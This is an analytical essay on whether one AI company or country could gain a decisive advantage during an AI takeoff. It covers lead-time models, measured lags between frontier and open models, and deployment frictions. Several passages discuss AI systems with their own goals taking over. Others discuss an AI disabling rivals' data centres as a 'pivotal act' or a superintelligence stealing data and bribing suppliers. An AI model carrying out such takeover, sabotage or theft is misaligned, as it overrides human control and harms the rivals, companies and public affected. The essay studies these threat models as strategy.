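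In the ChinaTalk interview *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers*, Ding argues that Britain pulled ahead of France and the Netherlands because it was better at adopting iron machinery and mechanisation on a large scale, a slow process that affected the whole economy. Many earlier theorists thought that a country rises by dominating the most dynamic new industry, such as cotton in the eighteenth century, but Ding says cotton gets too much attention. According to *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, a set of reviews by Drezner, Wei and colleagues (2025), trade associations helped Britain mechanise by supporting a large class of mechanical and civil engineers and connecting them with scientists and entrepreneurs.

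Ding finds the same pattern in later periods. Germany had the leading chemists of the late nineteenth century, but the United States gained more because it applied basic chemical processes and machine tools across many industries. In the 1980s Japanese companies dominated consumer electronics and other new industries, and many people expected Japan to overtake the United States. It never did, which Ding attributes to computers spreading faster and further through the American economy.

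He also applies the theory to AI, and thinks the United States is currently better placed than China because its AI specialists are more widely spread through the economy. If he is right about the past, the first company or country to build a powerful AI should not expect to dominate other great powers simply because it was first. Most of the benefit would come from putting the AI to work in thousands of organisations, and rivals could see that happening.

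The theory has weaknesses, though. Drezner complains that it works only in hindsight, because nobody can be sure in advance which technologies will be general-purpose. It also involves delays so long that a change in leadership may come decades after its causes, and it leaves out politics almost entirely. In their joint review of the book, Wei and Solingen want to know beforehand which institutions help a technology spread, rather than infer good institutions from a good outcome. Ding told an interviewer in ECIPE (2025) that the book is not a complete explanation of Britain's rise and covers only how technology contributed, if technology was in fact the driving force.

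Ding's theory is about which economy leads over several decades, but a pivotal act would not require the technology to be widely adopted first. The British navy used the *Nemesis* in China without waiting for every workshop to have a steam engine. Likewise, a company with an AI able to disable every rival's data centre would not have to wait for farms and hospitals to adopt it. Wide adoption would, however, strengthen the defenders.

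### How AI differs

Speed is the most obvious difference. The classic period of the Industrial Revolution lasted about seventy years, long enough for even a slow legislature or a complacent court to change its mind. After repealing the ban on emigration, Parliament took nineteen years to repeal the ban on exporting machinery. If an AI takeoff lasts about four years, as Davidson forecasts, governments that react at that pace will miss the whole transition. A shorter transition mostly favours the leader, because rivals have less time to copy its methods and prepare defences, although the leader could also more easily miss a brief opportunity.

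AI development is more concentrated than the cotton industry was and, in some ways, more secretive. Thousands of people worked in cotton mills, and visitors like Lowell could walk round them. Only a few companies can afford to train the most advanced AI systems, and a company can use its best one internally for months without letting outsiders see it. This makes a clean moment for decisive action more likely, but rivals' secrecy also makes it harder for the leader to know that it is ahead, and employees can change jobs and take ideas with them, much as Slater did.

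A finished AI is far easier to copy than a cotton mill. Slater had to rebuild his machines part by part, but anyone who steals an AI's weights, the large file of numbers that stores its abilities, can run it almost immediately on suitable chips. Easy copying makes a lead more fragile and a clean moment for decisive action less likely, at least if the leader's computer security is poor. But the leader can make copies too. Britain needed years to train more engineers, while a company with enough chips can run thousands of extra copies of its best system within days. This increases the company's advantage if it keeps the weights safe.

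Advanced chips are much easier to control than eighteenth-century machinery. A competent carpenter could build a spinning jenny, an early spinning machine. The equipment for making advanced chips has thousands of parts, many of them highly specialised products from other countries, as *Export Controls During the Industrial Revolution* points out, and modern governments are far better at enforcing trade restrictions than Britain was in 1800. A state that controls an essential part of the supply chain may therefore be able to hold back its rivals for longer than Britain could. It probably cannot do this alone, because the most advanced chips come mainly from Taiwan and the machines that print their finest patterns come from the Netherlands. This concentration makes it more likely that a small group of cooperating states could control the transition, and less likely that a private company could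 do so without them.

Finally, AI systems may come to act for themselves. To use steam engines, a country needed people who knew how to run them, which is why skilled workers matter so much in Ding's account. Wei and Solingen ask whether AI is a special case, because it replaces workers and its ability to replicate itself could become the main reason it spreads. If so, AI could spread through an economy without waiting for schools and companies to train people. That might strengthen the leader's rivals sooner, or let the leader pull away before they adapted.

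AI systems with goals of their own could also take the place of Britain, France and the United States in the analogy, with all of humanity in the position of China in 1842. Gradualists tend to imagine companies and governments as the powerful group, holding one another in check. Rivalry between AI systems might prevent any one of them from taking over, but they could still cooperate against our interests.

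## Whether a leader can still pull ahead in a continuous takeoff

No country got far enough ahead during the Industrial Revolution to dominate all the others, but a faster transition might give a leader a better chance. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo made this case in 2019. He accepted his opponents' view of the future, which Christiano had described as "like the Industrial Revolution but 10x-100x faster", and argued that there was still at least a 30% chance that a single AI project, or a single AI, would be able to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

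He didn't expect a human group to use the advantage to conquer anyone. He worried that an AI with the wrong goals might do so, and hoped that a project with a well-behaved AI might help the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorised AGI projects. Enforcing such a ban would be a pivotal act, so his argument bears on whether anybody could carry one out during a gradual takeoff.

### Thirty years of progress in three

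Kokotajlo compares countries at war to chess players, where a player rated 400 points above an opponent wins about 90% of the time. He thinks that if countries had similar ratings, then at several points in the last 300 years the strongest country would have been at least 400 points above the entire world of thirty years earlier. As an example, he imagines the Germany of 1939 arriving in 1910. He also points out that iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and that a fighter plane facing planes thirty years older would be limited only by its ammunition.

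He then divides the thirty-year lead by the increase in the speed of progress. If AI makes progress ten times faster than in the industrial era, a three-year lead should give the same advantage as a thirty-year lead did then. If progress is a hundred times faster, a lead of less than four months should be enough.

The thirty-year figure is a rough guess, and Kokotajlo says he is no historian. Germany's tanks and aircraft needed fuel and steel in quantities that Europe would have struggled to supply in 1910. When the United States invaded Afghanistan in 2001, many of the weapons there were left over from the 1980s war against the Soviet Union, yet the Taliban were back in power twenty years later. The comparison also involves great powers, which already had a sizeable share of the world's factories and soldiers. A single company sent back thirty years would have much less to work with.

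### Public and hoarded ideas

Kokotajlo uses a simple model to show how one project could get this far ahead without out-innovating everyone else combined. Each project discovers ideas and decides whether to publish or hoard them. Everyone can use published ideas, but a hoarded idea is available only to projects that discover it themselves.

Suppose the world has published 1,000 ideas, the leader has kept another 100 to itself, and the next project has kept 10 to itself. The leader can use 1,100 ideas and its rival 1,010. The other projects together may be discovering far more than the leader, but none of them can use as many ideas. If access to more ideas helps a project discover new ones, the gap keeps growing.

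The leader has to keep its hoard secret for this to work. Kokotajlo doesn't expect leaks and spying to speed up 10 to 100 times along with everything else, because people will still work in ordinary companies and governments. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still took four years longer than the United States to build an atomic bomb. He thinks Britain's attempt to hoard its machinery failed because secrets leak much more easily from an entire economy than from one AI project.

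The leader might also give its ideas away by selling products that others can copy. Kokotajlo thinks a project could avoid this for about five years with funding from investors, a parent company or a government. When he wrote, DeepMind had never made a profit and was losing about a billion dollars a year. But relying on backers would be harder in a boom. Rivals that sold their technology could reinvest the proceeds, and a backer who was rich at the start might be fairly poor by comparison three years later. A government could still fund a secret project by taxing the boom.

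Other projects might form a coalition against the leader. Kokotajlo expects this to be difficult because he thinks AI research depends heavily on a few very talented people talking face to face. He adds that a successful coalition would itself be a project with a decisive strategic advantage. That may be true, but it would not have a clean moment in the sense used here, because its members would need one another's consent to act.

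In Kokotajlo's scenario, the leading companies "go quiet" early in the takeoff. One of them is a year ahead, but leaks, spying and sales reduce its lead to six months. He compares those six months to a lead of 15 to 150 years in the industrial era, although his own multiplier of 10 to 100 gives only 5 to 50 years. Much of that range is below the thirty years he started with.

### A lead in ideas and a lead in time

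A few months later, Kokotajlo realised he had made a more serious mistake, which he explains in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* ("DSA" is decisive strategic advantage). He had confused a lead in ideas (how many extra ideas the leader can use) with a lead in calendar time (how long a rival will need to reach the leader's current position). If everyone starts to innovate ten times faster, the rival can cover the same number of ideas in a tenth of the time, so the leader needs ten times as many hoarded ideas to stay three years ahead.

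He compares two projects that keep all their ideas to themselves to two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows as they speed up, but they remain three seconds apart. If the leading project instead discovers only 10% of its new ideas itself and gets the other 90% from public research, it is as if a strong wind were blowing on both cars and providing 90% of the first car's acceleration. The distance between them still grows slightly, but the time between them shrinks greatly.

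Kokotajlo had assumed a project that started with a three-year lead had a reasonable chance of keeping it. After the correction, he thought keeping it through the whole takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a thirty-year one during the twentieth century.

The following calculation is only an illustration. Suppose capability grows at a continuous rate g, so that a project T years ahead of its rival has exp(gT) times its rival's capability. (Here exp(x) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power x.) At g = 0.03, or about 3% a year, a thirty-year lead is a ratio of exp(0.9), which is 2.46. A one-year lead at the same rate is a ratio of only 1.03. If growth then becomes 10 or 100 times faster, the result depends on what happens to that lead:

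| Growth rate g | Ratio if the leader stays one year ahead | Time ahead if the ratio stays at 1.03 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 1.03 | 1 year |
| 0.3 | 1.35 | about 5 weeks |
| 3 | 20 | about 4 days |

If rivals always trail the leader by exactly a year, the leader passes the old thirty-year ratio of 2.46 once g exceeds 0.9. If everyone shares new discoveries immediately, the ratio stays at 1.03 no matter how fast progress becomes.

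The real world is likely somewhere in between. Suppose rivals get 90% of the progress at once and the remaining 10% a year late. Even at g = 3, the leader's ratio is exp(0.3), or 1.35. If the leader can keep 30% of the progress to itself for a year, the ratio is exp(0.9), the same 2.46 as before. So faster progress helps the leader only if the leader can keep a substantial part of it from rivals.

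None of this shows that a ratio of 2.46 would be enough to dominate anyone. Capability has no agreed unit, and an advantage in designing weapons may matter much more than the same advantage in writing legal contracts. In the discussion under his review, Kokotajlo accepts that the power to dominate may depend on the lead in ideas rather than calendar time. He would like to see data on whether the lead needed to dominate, measured in years, has shrunk as the world has produced ideas more quickly.

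### What survived the correction

Kokotajlo says his corrected argument leads to nearly the opposite conclusion, that the more widely a takeoff is distributed among projects, the less likely any one of them is to gain a decisive strategic advantage. He still thinks such an advantage is probably more likely in an AI takeoff than in earlier periods of rapid growth, because leaks and spying may not speed up as much as AI research does.

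A takeoff can last several years without being widely distributed. Kokotajlo suggests that a single company might do 30% of the strategically relevant research, and guesses that having this share at the start of the takeoff would probably be enough for a decisive strategic advantage. The calculation above also reaches its benchmark at 30%. The match is a coincidence, but the reasoning is similar, because a company that does so much of the research has much more to keep to itself.

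Christiano also conceded more than Kokotajlo had expected. He agreed that a major world power might pull ahead of the others technologically and eventually win a war easily, and that this would tend to take less time as progress accelerated. He was sceptical that a company could do the same. Kokotajlo replied that small groups often gain control of large ones, so a company might take over a government instead of fighting it.

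A leading state might not even need a war. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), a tentative essay by Tom Davidson, considers whether the leading country could simply become most of the world economy. If two economies both grow by 3% a year, their relative sizes never change. But if AI does the work, a country can use its output to build more AI systems and robots, which produce more output, so that a larger economy grows faster than a smaller one. Davidson models this with the equation Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is the economy's starting size and k is a constant. An economy twice as large as another then grows twice as fast at first. By the time the smaller one has grown by half, the larger one has tripled, and it is four times the size of its rival instead of twice. (Most economists, as Davidson notes, don't expect AGI to accelerate growth significantly.)

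Trade makes it harder for a leader to pull ahead. The United States has about a quarter of world output, so if all other countries traded freely with one another, they would outgrow it. A country or trading bloc would need more than half of world output to leave everyone else behind, and the United States and its allies together already have that much.

Davidson thinks copying is a more serious obstacle than trade. He concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large and well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. Its own companies would have good reasons to resist that effort. AI is most valuable when combined with workers, factories and raw materials, most of which are abroad, so American companies would compete to sell their AI's services to, say, German manufacturers. Davidson thinks a single company is less likely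 than a country to outgrow the world, but he calls the possibility "strikingly plausible".

### Whether copying speeds up too

Kokotajlo disputed the point about copying in the online discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*. Suppose China's AI systems are inventing things 100 times faster than people could. American engineers can buy a new Chinese product, take it apart and work out how to make it, but only at human speed, so the product is probably obsolete by the time they finish. He also expects spying to become much harder, because nobody can place a human spy in a company whose important secrets are known only to AI systems.

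Davidson agreed about the spies but doubted that they mattered much, because more technology spreads through sales and publications than through spying. He also asked why AI should speed up invention more than copying, given that a copier starts with extra clues. It turned out that Davidson had assumed both sides had similarly capable AI, while Kokotajlo had assumed that only one side had superintelligent AI, at least for some months.

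They largely agreed about what such a gap would mean during a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve AI software without needing more hardware. Davidson estimated that a six-month lead might be worth a millionfold increase in effective computing power, which counts better software as extra hardware. He compared this to having 1,000 times as many researchers, each thinking four times as fast and much more intelligently. He accepted that a country six months behind might well be unable to copy the leader's inventions quickly enough.

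But he expected the software explosion to slow down eventually, and the others would then get AI nearly as good as the leader's. If building factories and robots still took many years, they might have time to catch up. Kokotajlo thought the software explosion and the industrial buildout would overlap, and that the leader would already have most of the useful industry by the time the others' AI was nearly as good. Neither claimed to know how quickly AI could build an industrial economy, though the others' chance of catching up depends heavily on it.

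Some existing companies also have bargaining power. Davidson's example is ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced machines for printing chips. If the leading AI company offered it a bad deal, ASML could wait six months and work with the runner-up. Kokotajlo thinks a superintelligent AI could get around this, perhaps by stealing ASML's data or paying its suppliers to switch sides. He agrees that ASML is one of the hardest cases for the leader, but expects most other industries to have too many competing companies to hold out together.

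### How closely rivals follow the leader now

Current AI systems are much more closely matched than these scenarios require. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 had the highest score for about a year after its release in March 2023. The second-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year while today's top models barely survive* reports that the lead has changed 17 times since February 2024, with a median time at the top of about seven weeks. On a separate index that Artificial Analysis (2026) published in early September, Anthropic was first, OpenAI second and Meta third.

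A company can overtake its own model, so a model's short stay at the top doesn't show that a different company took the lead. The size of the gap between companies also matters. According to Epoch AI, the best Chinese models have been an average of seven months behind the American frontier since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are a useful test of how quickly capabilities become available to everybody. In October 2025 Epoch AI found them about three months behind the best closed models, a gap of around 7 points on its index. For the first months of 2026, it put the average lag at four months and 8 points. These estimates differ too little to be good evidence of a trend, but they show no sign of the lag shrinking. If the lag stayed at four months while progress became ten times faster, the leader's advantage in capability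 would grow, as in the middle column of the table above.

The true lag may also be longer. *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones, whose questions developers can't easily train for, and finds that the public tests may understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also notes that private tests may overstate the gap, because private testers often run open models through outside providers, some of which may degrade the models' performance.

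Several groups have measured the lag in cyber capabilities, which are particularly relevant to plans to disable other people's computers. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models 70 short hacking tasks and a set of longer simulated attacks. GLM-5.2, an open model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well on the short tasks as the best closed models from four months earlier. In a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, it got about as far as a closed model released nearly seven months earlier. AISI had found a lag of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, so on its tests open models are catching up.

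AISI warns that this may not continue. Two closed models released in April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability it had seen, and no open model had yet matched them. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tested GLM-5.2 and judged that it was probably the best open model for cyber tasks when it came out, but still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put its successor, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind.

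Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in May 2026 that China was 6 to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that ten weeks later the Chinese company Moonshot released a model that rivalled the best from Anthropic and OpenAI on important benchmarks. A model can do well on general benchmarks and still be worse at hacking, so the release doesn't refute Amodei's estimate.

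All of these lags measure how long ago the leader was as good as its rival is today. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 distinguishes this from the time the rival will need to become as good as the leader is today. Kokotajlo defines a calendar lead as this future catch-up time, which is harder to measure because it requires a forecast. If the leader's progress has recently accelerated and the rival's is about to do the same, the rival might need less time than the past lag suggests, but it might need much more if it runs short of chips.

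Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines how companies with about a tenth of the leaders' computing power have stayed so close. They make some discoveries themselves, but the richer companies probably make more. They also copy ideas. A small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release, and several laboratories built reasoning models within months of o1. Training their own models on the leaders' outputs probably helps them most, and might have the same effect as several times more computing power, though probably not ten times.

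The last method works only while the leaders let outsiders use their best models. If a company kept its best system for its own research, as in Kokotajlo's scenario of companies going quiet, its rivals would have no outputs to train on, and public indices would not show how far ahead it was. Epoch AI thought in April 2026 that AI's help with AI research was perhaps noticeable but not yet "game-changing", and expected this to change within a few years. A company with ten times as many chips as its rivals could then run far more AIs as researchers, and its lead might grow even if their share of the chips stayed the same.

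## How deployment frictions delay AI's effects on the economy and institutions

The third premise of the argument against a clean moment is that many separate actors deploy weaker systems before anyone has a superintelligent one. Deployment friction, meaning anything that delays the effect of an existing AI capability on the world, makes this less likely. Even if several companies have AI nearly as good as the leader's, hospitals, banks and ministries may not be using it.

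A world that is slow to adopt AI may be poorly prepared for whoever has the most powerful system, although people usually cite deployment frictions as a reason to doubt dramatic predictions about AI. They reason that if offices and courts take decades to change, nobody needs to expect an upheaval in the next few years.

### Why useful machines can take decades to matter

The economic historian Paul David gave the standard example of this delay in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). The first public power stations opened in the early 1880s, but in 1900 electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and electrification did little for manufacturing productivity before the 1920s.

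Owners had built their factories around a single steam engine. It turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the power down to each machine. Many owners at first replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and left everything else as it was, which saved some fuel but barely changed how anyone worked. The big gains came from giving each machine its own small motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work, put up lighter single-storey buildings, and stop one machine without stopping the others. But a company with an old factory that still worked had little reason to abandon it, and engineers had to learn how to design the new kind.

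A law firm that gives its lawyers a chatbot and changes nothing else is like the factory with one large motor, but it also faces frictions that the factory did not. *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper* (Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) points out that American rules against practising law without a licence may keep people from getting legal help directly from an AI. Even without those rules, cheaper legal work might not make it cheaper to win a case, because the opponent has the same tools. If both sides write ten times as many documents, each has ten times as many to answer, and the judge has to read them all.

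Unreliability matters most where mistakes have serious consequences. Epic, a company that makes software for hospitals, sold a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a 2025 conversation between Cotra and Narayanan, discusses why AI tools that write research reports are more useful than ones that go shopping. A reader can ignore a bad paragraph, but a wrong purchase costs money. An AI can therefore be excellent on average and still be unsuitable for work where a single error does serious harm.

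The parts of a job that AI doesn't do also limit how much it can speed up the whole job. If AI takes over work that accounts for half the time in a project and does it ten times faster, the project takes 55% of the original time. If AI does that work 10,000 times faster, the project still takes just over 50%. A software team whose AI writes code in seconds, for example, still has to decide what to build and check that the code works.

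The need for physical equipment also slows deployment. An AI can redesign a production line in an afternoon, but somebody still has to buy the machines, install them and wait for a grid connection. The NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence* reports that, nationally, industries that involve physical work, such as agriculture, transport and construction, use AI much less than information, finance and professional services do.

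### AI as normal technology

In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor base a general account of AI on delays like these. They distinguish between invention, innovation and diffusion. Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, illustrates the distinction with a new language model. Creating the model is invention, using it to power a better legal research tool is innovation, and getting law firms to adopt the tool widely is diffusion.

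In a later guide on their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor divide diffusion further. Individual users have to learn what a product is good for, which is slow but fairly predictable. Organisations and laws also have to change, which often requires many people to agree and may not happen for decades. Their example is air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology even though everybody can see the downsides of the delay.

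Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI's benefits and risks come mainly from its deployment. They don't expect capabilities to stop improving, so they think people shouldn't find their view more convincing when a new model disappoints or less convincing when one impresses. Even an AI that could improve its own design would face most of the same obstacles to deployment, since it can't change licensing laws or hospital procedures by rewriting its code.

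They also complain that people confuse access with use. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, but apparently took another year to reach 200 million. Almost a year after OpenAI released its first "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used one on any given day.

The best-known reply is *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project. Kokotajlo and others at the project wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and superintelligence soon follows. The project argues that Narayanan and Kapoor focus on the most cautious institutions, but that the most aggressive users will set the pace. A hospital may spend years approving a sepsis tool, but its doctors can open ChatGPT without asking anyone. The project cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions.

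Narayanan and Kapoor prefer an American Medical Association (AMA) survey in which about 12% of doctors reported asking a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. The two surveys' figures are so far apart that they probably measure different things. A doctor who once asked a chatbot about a drug interaction might count in the first survey but not in the AMA's. Neither figure measures how often the AI changed what the doctor did.

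The project also doubts that time spent is the right measure. According to one study, 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. An official could still settle a country's tariffs in one session with a chatbot. The objection is fair, especially for decisive action, which might depend on a few hours' use by a few people. It is less relevant to the third premise, because a hospital or electricity company can't secure all its equipment in one session.

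The two sides later found they agreed about more than they had thought. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, both expect AI to spread fairly gradually until "strong AGI" arrives, meaning AI that can learn, adapt and work independently at least as well as the best humans. None of them would be very surprised if AI still could not reliably book a flight to Paris at the end of 2029. Both also accept that if anyone develops and deploys strong AGI within ten years, the world will not be normal at all. If strong AGI does come soon, the slow spread of weaker systems before it would count against the third premise.

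### How far businesses have adopted AI

The US Census Bureau surveys a nationally representative sample of businesses every two weeks. Until November 2025 it asked whether a firm used AI "in producing goods or services". It then began asking about use "in any business function", which is broader, so the older and newer figures are not comparable. On the old question, the Federal Reserve (2026) reports that adoption had risen by 3.9 percentage points in a year, or 68%, which implies a rise from just under 6% of firms to just under 10%.

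In late 2025 the increase in AI use seemed to be slowing or even reversing. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* gives an employment-weighted estimate that AI use, as measured by the old question, had fallen by a percentage point to 11%. In a separate tracker of working-age adults, daily use of generative AI at work rose only from 12.1% to 12.6% in a year.

Adoption has since grown slowly. In answer to the new question, about 18% of firms reported using AI at the end of 2025, and Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms* gives 19.8% for early May 2026. Use rose among firms with at least 20 employees but did not change significantly among smaller ones. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts overall use between 17% and 20% throughout these months and reports that 20% to 23% of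 businesses expected to use AI within the next six months.

Other surveys find many more users. *Firm Data on AI*, a working paper described in @IT's *AIで生産性は上がらない？* (2026), draws on a survey of executives at about 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Goldman Sachs surveyed 2,473 small businesses whose owners had taken part in its training programme, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026). The US Chamber of Commerce Foundation surveyed workers at small businesses, according to MH&L's *Half of Small Business Workers Use AI*. The Census Bureau also added detailed questions to its own survey between November 2025 and January 2026, and *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) analyses the answers.

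| Survey | Share using AI | How deeply they use it, or with what effect |
|---|---|---|
| Census supplement | 18% of US firms | 57% of users have it in three or fewer business functions |
| *Firm Data on AI* | 69% of firms in four countries | 89% of firms report no effect on productivity over three years |
| Goldman Sachs | 86% of its former participants | 18% of users have fully integrated it into core operations |
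| US Chamber Foundation | half of small-business workers | 6% of users automate workflows with minimal human involvement |

The figures in the first column depend heavily on whom the researchers ask and what they count as use. For example, business owners who volunteer for a Goldman Sachs programme are probably more ambitious than average. The last column is more consistent, because few users in any survey have reorganised their work around AI.

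The executives in *Firm Data on AI* used AI for about an hour and a half a week. They expected it to raise productivity by a total of 1.4% over the next three years, and 60% of firms expected no effect. They may be wrong, but firms that expect so little from AI are unlikely to reorganize around it quickly.

AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with some independence, are spreading faster in large organisations than in smaller ones. In a McKinsey survey reported in *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), 40% of organisations with revenue above $1 billion were scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Among smaller organisations, the share stayed at 22%. Use within any one part of a business was much rarer. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* reports that 12% of all respondents were scaling agents in IT and 3% in manufacturing. The survey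 drew 1,719 responses from 97 countries, but people answered online, so they may not represent businesses in general.

Some observers see much larger effects. The technology newsletter Exponential View (2026) quotes economist Erik Brynjolfsson's estimate that American productivity had risen by roughly 2.7%, with output growing strongly despite less labour. *Hyperproductivity* (Newman, 2025) describes software teams that build their own AI tools and report getting more done every week. A reader of *AI as Normal Technology* objected that AI companies' revenue had grown faster than that of almost any other companies in history, which would be hard to explain if hardly anyone found their products useful.

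Revenue is probably the best of this evidence, because customers tend to stop paying for tools they don't use. One good year of productivity growth could have several causes, and Newman acknowledges that the software teams are exceptional. Even if AI caused all of Brynjolfsson's 2.7%, that is far below the growth of about 19% a year that world output would need to double in four years.

### Short timelines leave little time for adoption

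Kokotajlo thinks that once superintelligence exists, world output will double in a year or less. If so, Christiano's slow takeoff can happen only if weaker AI first spreads widely enough to double the economy over four years. If superintelligence is only a few years away, there isn't enough time for that. In an earlier discussion, Kokotajlo said that if AGI arrived in 2030, Christiano's view would imply that output doubled between 2025 and 2028 and again during 2029. Almost half of the 2025 to 2028 period has passed, and the world economy is still growing at about its usual pace.

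Adoption figures make it hard to believe that superintelligence will arrive around 2030 in an economy that AI has already transformed. By Kokotajlo's account, Christiano mostly takes the lack of economic acceleration as a sign that AGI is further away, while Kokotajlo mostly takes it as a sign that the takeoff will be fast. Both interpretations are consistent with the adoption figures, so the figures cannot settle which is right.

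If the share of American firms using AI keeps rising by about two percentage points every four months, roughly as it did in early 2026, it will be a little under half at the end of 2030. In late 2025, Kokotajlo and two of his colleagues gave median dates for strong AGI of 2030, 2033 and 2035. New technologies often spread faster after a slow start, so this projection may be too low. But the Census survey counts a firm as a user even if it used AI for only one business function in the previous two weeks.

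An economy can also fail Christiano's test without any sudden change in AI. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* divides the economy into a part that AI drives and everything else. Suppose the AI part starts at 1% of output and quadruples every year, while the rest stays the same size.

| Year | AI part | Everything else | Total output | Growth in the past year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 99 | 100 | |
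| 1 | 4 | 99 | 103 | 3% |
| 2 | 16 | 99 | 115 | 12% |
| 3 | 64 | 99 | 163 | 42% |
| 4 | 256 | 99 | 355 | 118% |

The first twelve-month period in which output doubles starts near the end of year 2. Output grows by only about half in the four years before that, so the takeoff is fast in Christiano's sense, even though AI's contribution grows at a constant rate. If that contribution grew by a factor of 2.5 each year instead of 4, the takeoff would count as slow.

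But the connection between slow adoption and a fast takeoff depends on Kokotajlo's assumption that superintelligence will quickly double the economy. If superintelligence also had to wait for building permits and new power stations, output might take four years to double after it arrived, and only later double in a single year. That would be a slow takeoff by Christiano's definition, but it would not support the third premise, because the years of upheaval would come too late to prepare anyone for the first superintelligent system.

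Narayanan and Kapoor have a better defence of the premise. They don't believe anyone can develop strong AGI in a laboratory, because an AI learns difficult real-world work by doing it, and people will let it take on riskier work only as it proves reliable. Self-driving cars improved this way for more than twenty years, because each larger trial had to wait until the smaller one seemed safe. If all demanding skills develop this way, wide deployment has to come before superintelligence, and deployment frictions also slow the development of AI itself.

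The AI Futures Project replies that self-driving cars took so long because the AI of the time needed far more experience than a person does. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months, and the project argues that later AI systems may not need much more experience than that. Cotra, then an adviser at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, worried that companies would train AI on simulations and their own internal work, and would put most of their effort into improving AI and only enough into products to keep investors interested. The public would then see most of the effects at the end of the takeoff.

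Narayanan thinks this is unlikely, but he accepts that an agent that learned a hard practical skill mostly in a laboratory, or a general personal assistant that worked out of the box, would be evidence against his view. Driving is only one example for either side. An AI that learned office work from a few weeks of examples would be much better evidence than the adoption surveys.

### Fast and slow adopters

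National averages are a poor guide to who will have AI at a critical moment, because adoption varies widely between sectors. Digital Watch puts AI use in early May 2026 at 39.7% in the information sector and about 14% in retail. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that 50% to 60% of very large firms in information, finance and professional services used AI. Programmers changed how they worked within months. *November Inflection* (2026) dates the change to the release of two new models in November 2025. Its writer, who had programmed for almost forty years, stopped writing code by hand at about that time.

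AI companies face even fewer obstacles. They know how to use the technology, little regulation limits their internal use of it, and their staff can try new models before anyone else. They can also use it for AI research. The AI Futures Project's argument depends mostly on adoption by these companies, governments and armed forces, and very little on adoption by retailers or farms.

In Cotra's account, Narayanan asks when AI will have replaced the last job, which depends on the most conservative profession, while she asks where AI will first have explosive consequences. A criminal can use AI to write malicious software without a regulator's approval, but the hospital he attacks may need months to test and install the update that would have stopped him.

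This makes the third premise partly true. A clean moment requires that only one actor have a chance to intervene, and that condition probably won't be met, because the leading company will still face other AI companies that use their own systems heavily. A clean moment also requires that the rest of the world be too weak to stop whichever company acts first. That condition could still be met, because hospitals, water companies and many public agencies may be hardly better protected than they are today.

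Slow adopters can get some protection from fast ones. If the maker of a widely used operating system uses AI to find flaws in it, the company can send repairs to millions of computers whose owners have never used AI. Cloud providers can do the same for the machines they run. Defence therefore doesn't require every firm in the Census survey to adopt AI, but the owners of old or specialised equipment, which is common in hospitals and power stations, still have to install the repairs.

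### Frictions that better AI could remove

Some deployment frictions fade as AI improves, so they mostly hold back weaker systems. Current AI makes strange mistakes, so companies have to check its work, decide which tasks are safe to give it and redesign procedures around its weaknesses. Cotra suspects that much of this unreliability comes from a few missing abilities, particularly noticing its own errors and learning from a few examples. If AI reached human level at those, companies might not have to spend years making each product reliable.

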